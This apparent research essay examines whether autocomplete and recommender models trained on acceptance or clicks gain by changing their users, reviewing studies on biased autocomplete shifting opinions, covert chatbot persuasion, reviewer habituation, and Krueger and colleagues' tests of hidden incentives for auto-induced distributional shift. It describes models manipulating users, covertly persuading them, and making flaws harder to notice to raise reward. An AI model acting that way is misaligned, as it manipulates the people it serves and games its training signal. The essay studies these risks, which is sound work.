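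Their definitions also apply here. A *stable pair* is a stable model together with a population that has finished reacting to it, which in this example is style 0.3 with readiness 0.31. Their optimal model has the lowest loss after the population has settled, which is style 0.5. They don't discount the future, so their optimum corresponds to the last row of the table. He and colleagues also optimize for the settled population, and explain that over a long enough run the average score approaches the settled population's score.

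In the autocomplete example, users begin to respond one period after the company deploys a model, whereas in the model of Brown and colleagues the population begins to respond in the same round. If users in the example responded that early, even a company that counted only the current round would do best with style 0.32. A short horizon therefore removes the incentive completely only if users don't change at all before the score is measured.

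Memory can also prevent retraining from converging. Brown and colleagues give an example in which each outcome equals 1, plus ε times the previous outcome, plus ε times the model's prediction. Retraining sets the prediction equal to the previous outcome, so each change in the outcome is 2ε times the previous change. The process converges only if ε is below one half. Without the memory term, it would converge for any ε below 1. This problem doesn't arise in the autocomplete example, because h doesn't affect which style is best for the current users.

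A real company doesn't know the function H, so an engineer who wanted the optimal style would have to learn how users respond. Ray, Drusvyatskiy and colleagues (2022), in *Decision-Dependent Risk Minimization in Geometrically Decaying Dynamic Environments*, do this by keeping each decision in place until the population has nearly settled. With λ = 0.1, users take 22 periods to complete 90 percent of their adjustment.

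Izzo, Ying and Zou (2021), in *How to Learn when Data Gradually Reacts to Your Model*, avoid the wait. They use recent deployments to estimate how much one period of exposure changes the population and how much of the population's previous state persists. In the autocomplete example, raising x by one unit raises next period's readiness by 0.02, and 90 percent of any readiness carries over. Their formula for the long-run effect then gives

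0.02 / (1 − 0.9) = 0.2

which is the slope of H. An effect of 0.02 per period might be hard to notice in a short test, but it adds up to ten times as much.

### When long completions wear out trust

The example assumed that long completions make people less selective. They could have the opposite effect. Perhaps long blocks look finished but often contain mistakes, and after cleaning up enough of them, developers trust the tool less. Reversing the sign gives

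H(x) = 0.25 − 0.2x

Retraining still settles at style 0.3, because the best style for users as they are hasn't changed. But readiness and acceptance now both settle at 19 percent. The optimal style is 0.1, where readiness is 23 percent and the style lowers acceptance by 2 points, to 21 percent. The discount formula is the same except for a minus sign in front of the 0.2, so a longer horizon now moves the model toward shorter suggestions, which wear out users' trust less.

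Online advertising has a well-known effect of this kind. In *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) describe Google's work on *ads blindness* and *ads sightedness*, which are decreases and increases in how likely users are to interact with ads. According to *User Response in Ad Auctions* (2023), Google's large experiments showed that low-quality ads make people less likely to interact with later ads, even good ones, while high-quality ads have the opposite effect. *Focus on the Long-term* (2022), a blog post on this research, reports that showing more ads raises revenue at first but lowers it later, and that Google halved advertising on mobile devices as a result.

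*Preferences Evolve And So Should Your Bandits* (2023) turns the same idea into a learning problem that closely resembles the autocomplete example. Each ad has its own chance of being clicked and also changes how likely the user is to click on later ads. Clickbait attracts immediate clicks but makes later ones less likely, so a learner that counts only immediate clicks will show too much of it.

Ray and colleagues found another case in which planning for long-term effects helped users. They simulated parking prices with data from a San Francisco pilot project that aimed to keep the share of occupied spaces near a target. Prices that accounted for drivers' gradual responses brought occupancy closer to the target and lowered parking rates overall.

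A long horizon is therefore not harmful in itself. Whether H is positive or negative, the model gives up 2 points of immediate acceptance to gain 4 points of readiness.

### Assumptions behind the numbers

The example treats all users as one person with a single h. But the voters simulated by He and colleagues move further in whichever direction they already lean, toward the party's position or away from it. If long completions similarly made novices less careful and experts more suspicious, the average H could stay flat even though both groups had changed a lot. The incentive would then disappear for a model that uses one style for everybody, but return if the model could choose a style for each group.

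The example also assumes that users change only because of the model. *Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) lets a share α of the data come from a source that the model doesn't affect. If half of the users' readiness came from such a source, the optimal style would be 0.4 rather than 0.5, while the stable style would stay at 0.3. That source can also change over time, so a company might struggle to tell whether a gain of a point or two came from the model or from a new programming language or a busy season.

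The results also depend on H being a straight line and on users recovering their old habits as fast as they lost them. The second assumption may be too optimistic for someone who is out of practice at checking code. There is little real data for choosing better numbers. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, know of no study that built a dataset by deploying a series of models in the real world and recording how people responded to each. Researchers in this field mostly use simulated responses, sometimes combined with a real dataset.

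Finally, the example assumes that users never leave. *Modeling Churn in Recommender Systems with Aggregated Preferences* (2025) has a case that shows how much departures can matter. Half of the users like items from category A with probability 0.95 and items from category B with probability 0.79. For the other half, the probabilities are 0.10 and 0.81. Users leave after the first recommendation they dislike. About 53 percent of users would like a first recommendation from A, compared with 80 percent for B. Yet always recommending A produces about 9.6 liked items per user, compared with 4.0 for B, because the users who like A stay much longer. Users would like about 91 percent of all recommendations under A and 80 percent under B, although nobody's taste has changed. A suggestion model could raise its acceptance rate in the same way, by driving away the users who reject the most suggestions.

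## What suggestions can change in the people who use them

In the autocomplete example, a made-up function H set how strongly the model's style affected users' readiness to accept suggestions. If style had no such effect on real users (a flat H), a model would gain nothing from trying to change them, however long its horizon.

A nearly flat H would leave almost no incentive either, because the gain grows with the square of the influence. In the example, readiness rose by 0.2 per unit of style, and the optimal style raised acceptance by 2 percentage points over the stable one. If readiness had risen by only 0.02, a tenth as much, the optimal style would have been 0.32 and would have raised acceptance by only 0.02 percentage points, a hundredth as much.

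Suggestions could increase later acceptance in several ways. Users might pick up the model's style or come to share the opinions it often expresses. They might write more of what it can predict, or check its suggestions less closely. People who dislike the suggestions might also stop using the tool, which would raise the acceptance rate without changing any user's behavior while using it. There are good experiments on writing and opinions, weaker evidence on checking, and almost none on who stops using the tool.

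### Style and choice of words

In *Predictive Text Encourages Predictable Writing* (Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos, 2020), 109 people typed captions for twelve photographs on a phone keyboard. Each person wrote four captions with three suggested words always visible, four with suggestions that appeared only when the software's confidence was high, and four with no suggestions. A word counted as predictable if it was among the software's top three predictions before the writer typed its first letter, whether or not the keyboard showed them.

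Captions written with suggestions were slightly shorter and had, on average, about one fewer unpredictable word than captions written without them, which averaged 6.7. Arnold and colleagues think suggestions sometimes lead people to skip a word. For example, someone about to type "green tennis court" sees "tennis" on the screen, taps it, and leaves out "green".

If people kept writing this way, their acceptance rate would probably rise, because the software can guess a predictable writer's next words more often. But the experiment doesn't show whether the change lasts. Each person wrote only four captions with each keyboard, and the order of the keyboards varied from person to person, which averages out any lasting effect instead of measuring it. Arnold and colleagues note that people might behave differently after longer use, especially if they came to trust the keyboard more.

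Suggestions can also pull people toward a particular style. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024), 60 people from India and 58 from the United States wrote about a favorite food, a public figure and a festival, then wrote an email asking their boss for two weeks off. Just over half had autocomplete from OpenAI's GPT-4o. On a similarity scale with a maximum of 1, Indian and American essays averaged 0.48 without suggestions and 0.54 with them. The Indian writers moved further toward the Americans' normal style than the Americans moved toward theirs. A classifier correctly identified the writer's country for 83 percent of emails written without suggestions and 60 percent of those written with them.

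The Indian participants accepted 25 percent of suggestions in an average task, compared with 19 percent for the Americans. But they edited suggestions in more of their tasks and gained less speed from each one they accepted. Training a model on acceptance would therefore reward it as if it had served the Indian participants better.

An experiment summarized in the US National Science Foundation's repository suggests that suggestions that favor a topic can also change what people talk about. In the experiment, 200 people introduced themselves with help from an assistant that favored one of three topics: interests, work or hospitality.

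All of these experiments compare text people wrote with suggestions to text they wrote without them. The differences could come entirely from people accepting words as they appeared, which is same-step influence. To test whether anyone's taste had changed, the researchers would have needed to remove the suggestions and check whether people kept writing in the new style.

### Opinions

People are more willing to accept text they agree with, so if a model brought its users' views closer to those it tends to express, they might accept more of its later suggestions. One experiment provides evidence for both steps, though not for the whole sequence.

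In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people in the United States to reply to a post about whether social media is good for society. A third of them wrote alone. The others had autocomplete from GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, which had hidden instructions to argue for one side. People whose assistant favored social media were about twice as likely to argue that it was good as those who wrote alone, and an assistant that criticized social media had a similar effect in the other direction.

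The participants then took a survey. Of those with the favorable assistant, 45 percent said social media was good for society, compared with 35 percent of those who wrote alone. This was a shift of 0.22 standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how much people's answers vary, and researchers usually call a shift of 0.2 small. The critical assistant moved opinions by 0.19 standard deviations in the other direction.

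People accepted more suggestions when the model shared their opinion. However, Jakesch and colleagues asked participants about their prior opinions only after the writing task, and the assistants had already influenced those answers a little. Some people may therefore have seemed to agree with the model because they had accepted its suggestions. The assistant also influenced the first sentence about as strongly as the last. If each suggestion had made people more receptive to the next, this influence should have grown.

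A later paper from some of the same researchers, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, reports two experiments with 2,582 people in total. The topics included the death penalty and whether felons should be allowed to vote. Biased autocomplete again moved people's opinions toward the views it favored, more than reading the same suggestions as ordinary text did. Warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, didn't reduce the effect.

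According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, opinions shifted by almost half a point on a five-point scale, and people who hadn't accepted any suggestions shifted too. An acceptance log would not record this influence. Under Cursor's published reward, each of those rejected suggestions would have lowered the model's reward by 0.25, even if it had helped change the reader's mind.

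Both teams measured opinions shortly after people finished writing. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) offers some evidence on how long such effects last. People in the UK discussed political issues with chatbots that were trying to persuade them, and a month later between 36 and 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained. If the shifts caused by autocomplete faded at the same rate, a shift of 0.2 standard deviations would shrink to about 0.08 after a month.

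### Eight weeks of covert argument

A suggestion model could offset this fading by repeating its influence every day. The best evidence on whether small influences add up is *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026). They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot. The third also used an ordinary chatbot but then had one conversation in which it openly tried to persuade them.

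Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, or 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the political risk from chatbots, because outside an experiment nobody has to take part in a persuasive conversation.

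This is strong evidence against the idea that weak influence becomes powerful just by lasting a long time. The covert chatbot's effect was about a sixth of what Jakesch and colleagues found after a writing task of about six minutes. A likely reason is that their participants had to write about the topic, whereas people using a chatbot for everyday tasks may seldom mention economic policy. The covert chatbot also followed a fixed plan. A model that learned from users' responses could drop the arguments that failed, but only if its reward reflected the change in opinion.

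The result may not carry over to code, because the chatbot argued against what people already believed, while a code suggestion is meant to save them work. Suggestions also appear much more often than conversations about economic policy. In the Microsoft logs described earlier, each programmer saw an average of 316 suggestions in two weeks, or about 30 per working day. And a developer can end up accepting more code just by reading it a little less carefully, without being persuaded of anything.

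However, political opinions rarely face as clear a test as code does. Bad code often fails, sometimes within seconds, and the failure gives developers a reason to be more careful next time. A model that made developers careless could therefore lose their trust, as in the version of the autocomplete example where long completions gradually reduce it.

### How closely developers check

Most of the evidence on checking comes from code review, which is slower and more deliberate than autocomplete. A developer proposes a set of changes, called a pull request, and someone else approves it, comments on it or asks for revisions.

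In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu (2026) studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed pull requests from AI coding agents. Over seven months and 11,429 reviews, their approval rate rose from 30.1 percent in their early reviews to 36.8 percent in their later ones. They also made 22 percent fewer comments on particular lines of code.

The increase remained after Yu controlled for the date, which should account for much of any effect of AI agents improving over time. Approval of human-written pull requests fell over the same period, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general.

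Yu thinks the best explanation is habituation under a growing workload, meaning that reviewers increasingly approve changes out of habit. Reviews also took about 3.5 times as long to arrive, which Yu interprets as more time in a queue and less time spent reading, but the delay doesn't show how long anyone spent on the code. The typical pull request stayed the same size, but the changes could have become easier to review, for instance if people learned which jobs to give the agents.

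Workload is also a likely factor in the decline in review comments that *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports for open-source AI projects at 224 organizations. By June 2026, the rate of comments had fallen to 36 percent of its early 2024 level on pull requests with signs of AI use, and to 46 percent on those without. Over roughly the same period, the amount of code from a typical regular contributor nearly tripled. Reviewers with that much more to read would probably comment less even if they trusted AI no more than before. The gap between 36 and 46 percent might reflect something specific to AI code, although some of the other pull requests probably contained undetected AI code.

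Developers' own accounts are mixed. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports that 46 percent of surveyed developers worried that relying too much on AI would make reviews shallower. They offered strategies for the other severe problems they reported with AI review, but none for this one. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) surveyed developers twice and found a moderate shift toward verification work among those who answered both times. Some of them said they spent more effort on checking, but one recalled having used the tools "a lot more cautiously" six months earlier.

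It's hard to know how much of this applies to autocomplete, where people may scrutinize suggestions less to begin with. In the experiment with Indian and American writers, 69 percent of rejected suggestions were dismissed within half a second, often perhaps without being fully considered. However, habits may form more easily when a decision takes half a second and comes up dozens of times a day.

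### Acceptance over months of use

Copilot users accept a larger share of its suggestions as they keep using it. In *Sea Change in Software Development*, Dohmke, Iansiti and Richards (2023) analyzed data from 934,533 users. According to ITPro's *GitHub: 30% of Copilot coding suggestions are accepted*, these users accepted 28.9 percent of suggestions during their first three months and 32.1 percent during the next three, with the rate approaching 34 percent in the sixth month.

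This could be because suggestions made people more accepting, because developers learned to write comments and function names that lead to better suggestions, or because GitHub improved the model in the meantime. The published figures don't separate these explanations.

The average acceptance rate could rise by the same amount if less accepting users quit, even if no individual changed. Suppose that half of new users accept 20 percent of suggestions and the other half accept 38 percent, for an average of 29 percent. If seven in ten of the less accepting users quit and everyone else stayed, the average would be about 34 percent. That is a lot of departures, but fewer could still explain part of the increase. To rule this out, the analysis would have to follow the same people from their first month to their sixth. ITPro's summary doesn't make clear whether Dohmke and colleagues did this, and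 there doesn't seem to be a published study of which users abandon a suggestion model.

### Warranted trust and reduced scrutiny

Even if the same people accept more suggestions over time, that may be reasonable. Their trust is *warranted* if they accept more because the suggestions have proved good. Warranted trust can include checking less, because checking takes time.

Suppose that it takes c seconds to check a suggestion, that accepting a flawed one unread costs L seconds of repairs, and that a share e of suggestions are flawed. If a check always finds the flaw, checking saves time when

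e × L > c

If a check takes 10 seconds and a missed flaw costs five minutes, checking is worthwhile when more than one suggestion in 30 is flawed. With a flaw rate of 2 percent, a developer saves time by skipping the check. With a rate of 10 percent, skipping it saves 10 seconds but costs 30 on average. (This counts only the developer's own time. A security hole that harms customers would make L much larger.)

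Less checking is therefore a problem when users underestimate e. A model can lower their estimate by making fewer mistakes or by making mistakes that are harder to notice, and training on acceptance rewards both.

The table below uses invented numbers to show three ways for the acceptance rate to rise from 30 to 34 percent.

| Situation | Share of suggestions that are good | Good suggestions accepted | Flawed suggestions accepted | Overall acceptance |
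|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 35% | 10% | 30% |
| The model improves | 96% | 35% | 10% | 34% |
| Users get better at judging | 80% | 41% | 6% | 34% |
| Users check less | 80% | 38% | 18% | 34% |

These cases differ in how often users accept flawed suggestions. A company could measure this by showing users a few suggestions with known errors and removing each one as soon as a user accepts it. It could also trace bugs that were fixed later back to the suggestions that introduced them, although this would miss flaws that nobody has found. If users accept flawed suggestions more often although the model has not improved, they are probably checking less without good reason.

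It would also help to see how developers react when the quality of suggestions drops. Those whose trust is warranted should notice and start checking again sooner than those who accept out of habit. Code review data like Yu's can't show this unless someone independently assesses the quality of the code.

### The effect that nobody has demonstrated

No study has shown that receiving suggestions causes people to accept later ones they would otherwise have rejected. Without this carry-over influence, a long-horizon suggestion model would not benefit from changing its users.

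Some findings look similar but could have other explanations. Copilot's filter gave a large weight to whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, but acceptances would also cluster if some files were easier to complete. In the experiment with Indian and American writers, people accepted 9.2 percent of suggestions in the first third of a task, 12.1 percent in the second and 15.9 percent in the last. The researchers thought suggestions might have become more useful as the model had more text to work from. Their logs could help test this, because the model loses that text when a new essay begins, while a habit of accepting should persist. An autocomplete study with nine participants found no effect of past suggestions on acceptance, but it could easily have missed a modest one.

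Experiments on judgment come closer. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people decided whether sets of twelve faces looked more sad or more happy. On each of 300 trials, they answered before seeing a biased AI's answer, so the researchers could check whether earlier trials had changed their judgment. Interacting with the AI made people's own judgments more biased. They also switched their answer on about a third of the trials where the AI disagreed with them.

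*Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* describes a similar test with pictures of tissue samples. People first classified samples with AI advice that was wrong for one type, then classified more without advice so the researchers could measure how far the AI's errors carried over. A warning about AI error reduced the effect, unlike in the essay experiments. But both studies measured people's answers, and a person could adopt an AI's mistakes without becoming more willing to accept its advice.

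The closest evidence from a commercial product is Google's research on ads blindness, which found that the quality of past ads affects how likely people are to interact with later ones. Clicking an ad is a different decision from accepting code, but the finding shows that a product can change how its users respond to it and that a company with enough traffic can measure the change.

A similar experiment with a suggestion model would randomly give developers one of two versions for several months, then switch everyone to the same version. If the two groups then accepted different shares of the same suggestions, their earlier experience would be the likely cause. The researchers would also have to record who stopped using each version. If one version drove away its most demanding users, those who remained would accept a larger share on average, even if none of them had become more accepting.

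## Experiments on when a learner exploits its effect on its own data

Even if suggestions make people more accepting, a model will learn to exploit this only if its training method gives it credit for the gain. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) contains the first tests of which training methods do this. The learners interacted with small simulations instead of people, so the researchers could control exactly how a learner's outputs changed its later data. They found that a method that ignores these effects can start to exploit them when engineers add a second process that selects among the learners, even though the measure of success stays the same.

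Krueger and his coauthors use the term *auto-induced distributional shift* for a change in a learner's data caused by the learner's own outputs. They wanted to know when a learner would use this shift to improve its score. Work on performative prediction studies the same phenomenon, but mostly looks for ways to reach a good model despite it.

Krueger, Maharaj and colleagues first presented the idea in a 2019 workshop paper, *Misleading meta-objectives and hidden incentives for distributional shift*. They warned that adding such a selection process could "create" an incentive to change users. The 2020 paper uses "reveal" instead, because the opportunity to gain by changing users exists whether or not a particular learner can find it.

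### Present, hidden, revealed and pursued incentives

A news site's recommender can change its data in two ways. It can change who the users are, which statisticians call *covariate shift*. Inflammatory stories, for example, may attract people with extreme views and drive moderates away. The recommender can also change what a given user wants, which is called *concept shift*. People who have seen a false story tend to find it more believable afterwards, and may then click on more stories like it. For a suggestion model, concept shift means that users change how readily they accept suggestions, and covariate shift means that the users who reject the most suggestions leave.

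Neither kind of shift is bad in itself. A collision alarm, for example, is meant to prevent crashes, and one that works well changes its own data by doing so.

Krueger and colleagues call an incentive for a behavior *present* if the behavior would improve the learner's score. They call it *revealed* to a learner that, with enough capacity and training, would learn the behavior more often than chance, and *hidden* from a learner that wouldn't. A learner *pursues* the incentive if it behaves that way.

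The autocomplete example contains an incentive to use longer completions, which is hidden from plain retraining but revealed to a learner with a long horizon. Even that learner might not pursue it, for instance if it never used long completions for long enough to learn their effect.

When a learner doesn't exploit its influence on its data, it is hard to tell why. It may have no way of getting credit for that influence, or it may have found the task too difficult. Krueger and colleagues therefore designed two "unit tests", environments so simple that a learner should pursue any incentive that its training reveals. A learner fails if it pursues the incentive to change its data and passes otherwise.

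A learner may still change users as a side effect even when its incentive to change them is hidden. Krueger and colleagues usually prefer hiding the incentive to rewarding the learner for keeping users as they are, because a learner with a reason to preserve people's preferences would also have a reason to withhold good arguments and new evidence from them.

### A deliberately wrong prediction

In the first test, a learner has no inputs and predicts two random numbers, A and B, at every step. Both average zero, so zero is the best prediction for each. A always has a variance of 1. B has a variance of σ² unless the learner's last prediction for A was above 0.5, in which case B is exactly zero.

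Predicting 0.5 for a number that averages zero adds 0.5², or 0.25, to the expected squared error, but it reduces the next step's expected error by σ². If σ² is 1, a learner that predicts zero for A has an expected error of 2 per step, summed over both numbers. A learner that keeps its prediction for A just above 0.5 has an expected error of about 1.25.

The plain learner uses gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the predictions to reduce the error on the current step. B's variance on that step is already fixed, so the adjustment always moves the prediction for A toward zero. Plain retraining also leaves out the effect of current predictions on later data.

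### A prisoner's dilemma against one's past self

The other test adapts the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if they both cooperated. Here the learner's opponent is its own choice on the previous step. Its reward is:

| | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last step | −1/2 | −1 |
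| Cooperated last step | 1/2 | 0 |

In either row, defecting earns half a point more than cooperating on the current step. But it lowers the next step's reward by one point, because it puts the learner in the upper row. A learner that always defects gets −1/2 per step, and one that always cooperates gets 0.

Cooperating means giving up half a point now to gain a point later, so it is worthwhile when the discount factor γ is above 1/2. Krueger and colleagues set γ to 0, which should make the learner *myopic*, meaning that it optimizes only the present step's reward. A myopic learner should always defect. Defecting is the intended behavior in this test, unlike in most stories about the prisoner's dilemma, because cooperating means giving up present reward for a better future state.

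The plain learner uses REINFORCE, a basic policy gradient method, to adjust a single number that sets its probability of cooperating. Call this probability p. The long-run average reward is

p − p/2 − 1/2 = (p − 1)/2

so raising p by a small amount raises the average by half that amount. This gain combines a loss of 1/2 from the present choice with a gain of 1 from its effect on the next step. REINFORCE with γ = 0 counts only the loss, so it keeps lowering p.

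### What an outer loop changes

The plain learners passed both tests almost every time. Krueger and colleagues then added *population-based training*, a method that engineers use mainly to tune settings such as the learning rate while a model trains. It runs many learners in parallel and, after a set number of training steps called the *interval*, does the following:

1. It scores every learner.
2. It replaces the worst 20 percent with copies of the best 20 percent.
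3. It makes small random changes to the learners' settings.

This is an *outer loop*, a process that chooses among models or training settings by their measured results. An A/B test that decides which model to release can also act as one. Population-based training is an unusually powerful outer loop because it copies the learners' weights as well as their settings, many times during a single run. It can therefore select directly for weights that produce a shift that improves measured results.

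With population-based training, learners often failed both tests, even though each still used the same myopic method between rounds of selection. Failures were more common with large populations and short intervals between rounds. A large population is more likely to contain, by chance, a learner that does unusually well by cooperating, and selection then copies it. Short intervals allow more rounds of selection.

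The effect of short intervals is surprising, because frequent selection usually favors quick gains. In *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training*, Doulazmi, Lehuger and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in simulated control tasks. An agent that lowers its learning rate often improves at once but explores less, so frequent selection fills the population with agents that refine a mediocre solution. Over long runs, population-based training can do worse than random search. They address this by running several groups with different selection intervals and letting good solutions move between them.

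The two results are compatible, because the shortest intervals between comparisons are the most dangerous only when the benefit arrives just as quickly. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation brings its benefit after a single step. Users change more slowly, so in the autocomplete example, an outer loop that compared models after five periods would probably eliminate style 0.5 before its benefit arrived.

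### Selection over longer periods

Krueger and colleagues suspected that the outer loop revealed the incentive in two ways. One is that the outer loop can optimize reward over a longer period than the learner inside it does. To isolate this cause, they replaced population-based training with an outer loop that used REINFORCE to maximize total reward over the interval. Learners then cooperated only when the interval was longer than one step. That makes sense, because a single step's reward doesn't include the later benefit of cooperating.

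But population-based training produced cooperation even when the interval was one step, so a longer interval can't be the whole explanation. Krueger and colleagues attribute the rest to a correlation between successive actions. A learner that is cooperating now probably also cooperated a step ago, so it tends to be in the better row of the reward table. The outer loop favors that learner for its high reward, even though the advantage comes from its past cooperation and cooperating now reduces it.

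They illustrate this with five learners that always cooperate until one of them, learner 1, switches to defecting. Following their rules to the end gives this sequence, with selection after every step:

| Step | Learner 1 | Learner 2 | Learners 3–5 | What the outer loop does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | Replaces learner 2 with a copy of learner 1 |
| 2 | −1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | Replaces learner 1 with another defector |
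| 3 | −1/2 | −1/2 | 0 | Replaces learner 1 with a cooperator |
| 4 | −1 | −1/2 | 0 | Replaces learner 1 with another cooperator |
| 5 | 0 | −1/2 | 0 | Replaces learner 2 with a cooperator |
| 6 | 0 | −1 | 0 | Replaces learner 2 with another cooperator |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Has nothing left to correct |

Defection spreads at first because each new defector benefits from earlier cooperation. Once defectors face the effects of their own earlier defections, they score below the cooperators, and selection removes them.

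Cooperation is harder to start, because a lone cooperator among defectors earns −1 on its first step, the lowest reward in the group, and the outer loop immediately replaces it. However, Krueger and colleagues gave their learners random starting policies, so a large population would already have contained many that cooperated more than half the time.

### How a myopic learner can cooperate by mistake

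Correlation can produce cooperation even without an outer loop. Krueger and colleagues showed this with *Q-learning*, a method that estimates the value of each action from the rewards that followed it and usually takes the one with the higher estimate. They again set the discount factor to 0. The learner chose at random between its two actions one time in ten, so it took its preferred action 95 percent of the time.

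If the previous action were equally likely to be cooperating or defecting, the estimates would be the column averages in the reward table, which are 0 for defecting and −1/2 for cooperating, so the learner would defect. But the learner tends to repeat its actions, so most of its experience of cooperating comes just after it has cooperated, when the reward is 0, and most of its experience of defecting comes just after it has defected, when the reward is −1/2. Its estimate for cooperating can therefore be higher than its estimate for defecting.

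A cooperating learner occasionally defects at random. Each of these defections earns 1/2, which raises the estimated value of defecting until it overtakes that of cooperating. The learner then switches to defecting, but after the first step it mostly earns −1/2, so the estimated value of defecting soon falls again. The estimated value of cooperating barely changes in the meantime, because the learner rarely cooperates. The learner therefore goes back to cooperating, and the cycle repeats.

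In three of the first five runs, learners cooperated 80 to 90 percent of the time, and both estimates stayed near −0.07. In the other two runs, the learners settled on defecting. Across all 30 runs, 10 learners mostly cooperated. Runs of 50,000 steps, instead of the usual 3,000, showed that the behavior could last.

This result depended on the learner's starting conditions. Krueger and colleagues gave the learner one artificial memory of defecting twice in a row and earning −1/2, and set its previous action to "cooperate". Without this kind of start, the learner always defected. The experiment shows that a discount factor of 0 doesn't guarantee myopic behavior, but it provides little evidence about how often such learners behave non-myopically in practice.

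Learners have fallen into similar cycles with each other. In Banchio and Mantegazza's *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (2022), two Q-learners in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma can cooperate most of the time without any strategy of reward and punishment. The cause is again that each learner rarely updates its estimate for the action it isn't taking. Banchio and Mantegazza prove that the problem disappears if a learner updates its estimates for all actions at the same speed. *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) proves that learners that remember the previous round also reach cooperation if their initial estimates are optimistic enough.

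The same mistake could arise from suggestion logs. Suppose a company in the autocomplete example used style 0.3 for a year and then the longer style 0.5 for a year. Once users had adjusted to each style, they would accept 31 percent of suggestions in the shorter style and 33 percent in the longer one. A model trained on both years of logs, without a record of what users were accustomed to, would learn to prefer the longer style. But if the same users saw both styles at the same time, they would accept the longer one 2 percentage points less often. Training only on fresh data from a single version, as Cursor does, should reduce this risk.

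### A link to Newcomb's problem

In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues provide theory that helps explain why the cooperating Q-learners never settled down. They study environments in which rewards depend on the learner's policy as well as its current action. In one of their examples, drivers who learn that a type of self-driving car is always cautious may cut in front of it more often, so a careful maneuver becomes less useful the more routinely the car performs it.

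The name comes from Newcomb's problem, a thought experiment in which you can take an opaque box alone or together with a transparent one. A predictor has put money in the opaque box only if it predicted that you would leave the transparent one behind. Whatever is already in the boxes, taking both gets you more than taking one. But people who take only the opaque box end up richer, because the predictor has filled it.

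In Bell and colleagues' version of Newcomb's problem, taking one box pays 0 or 10, and taking both pays 5 or 15. Dividing these rewards by ten and subtracting one gives the four rewards in Krueger's prisoner's dilemma, with cooperating corresponding to taking one box. Krueger's learner plays against its own last action, whereas Newcomb's predictor responds to the learner's policy.

Bell and colleagues call a policy *ratifiable* if no other action would do better while the policy stays as it is. This closely resembles performative stability, with actions in place of models. They prove that a Q-learner can settle only on a ratifiable policy if it never stops exploring every action but does so less and less often, and its estimates become accurate. In Newcomb's problem, the only ratifiable policy is to take both boxes, even though taking one box is optimal.

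A learner of this kind can't settle on cooperating, but it can cooperate for long stretches if it never settles. Krueger's learners appear to have done this, although the theorem doesn't strictly cover them because their exploration rate stayed constant. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) treats the result as a reason to evaluate whole policies instead of single actions. For a suggestion model, that would fix the mathematical problem but also give the model credit for changing its users.

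### The simulated news site

Krueger and colleagues next built a toy news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step a user arrives, and the recommender predicts which article this type of user will click and puts one at the top. Two things then change:

- The user type's loyalty rises by 0.03 times its interest in the top article, which makes users of that type more or less likely to visit again.
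- Its interest in that kind of article rises by 0.003. The simulation then rescales its interests, so its interest in other kinds falls.

The changes in loyalty cause covariate shift, and the changes in interest cause concept shift. Both can make clicks easier to predict, because a recommender has less to learn when one type of user dominates the site or each type mostly wants one kind of article.

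The recommender was a small neural network. Krueger and colleagues trained groups of 20 with and without population-based training, using an interval of 10 steps and selecting for accuracy. They left out the random changes to settings, so the outer loop only copied successful recommenders over unsuccessful ones. They ran 20 trials, with the same random seeds in both conditions.

Selection made the recommenders more accurate and sped up their training. It also made the mix of users change faster, and made users' interests change both faster and more overall. The user base typically collapsed to a single type within a few hundred steps.

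Krueger and colleagues compared recommenders at the same level of accuracy, because faster change could be a side effect of better recommendations. Accurate recommenders show people articles they like and so increase their loyalty. Recommenders with population-based training caused more shift than those without it when accuracy was above 60 percent, but less when accuracy was low. The researchers suggest that only fairly strong recommenders can exploit the incentive.

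This comparison only partly separates skill from influence. Once users have become uniform, a recommender will score well partly for that reason, so accuracy is a result of the shift as well as a cause of it. The unit tests give clearer evidence, because in them a learner has to give up immediate reward to change its data.

The simulation can't show that real recommenders change their users, because Krueger and colleagues built that change into it. Every article shown at the top makes its readers more interested in its topic, so users shift even without an outer loop. The experiment tests whether selection increases the shift. The findings also held only when the user types began in roughly equal numbers and loyalty changed faster than interests. Krueger and colleagues conjecture that if interests change too fast, the recommender must keep relearning its task and the outer loop has little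 chance to exploit the shift.

### Context swapping

To hide the incentive again, Krueger and colleagues tried *context swapping*. They trained several learners in as many copies of the environment and moved each learner to a different copy after every step. If there are more learners than steps in an interval, no learner returns to a copy before the next round of selection, so any investment a learner makes benefits another learner instead.

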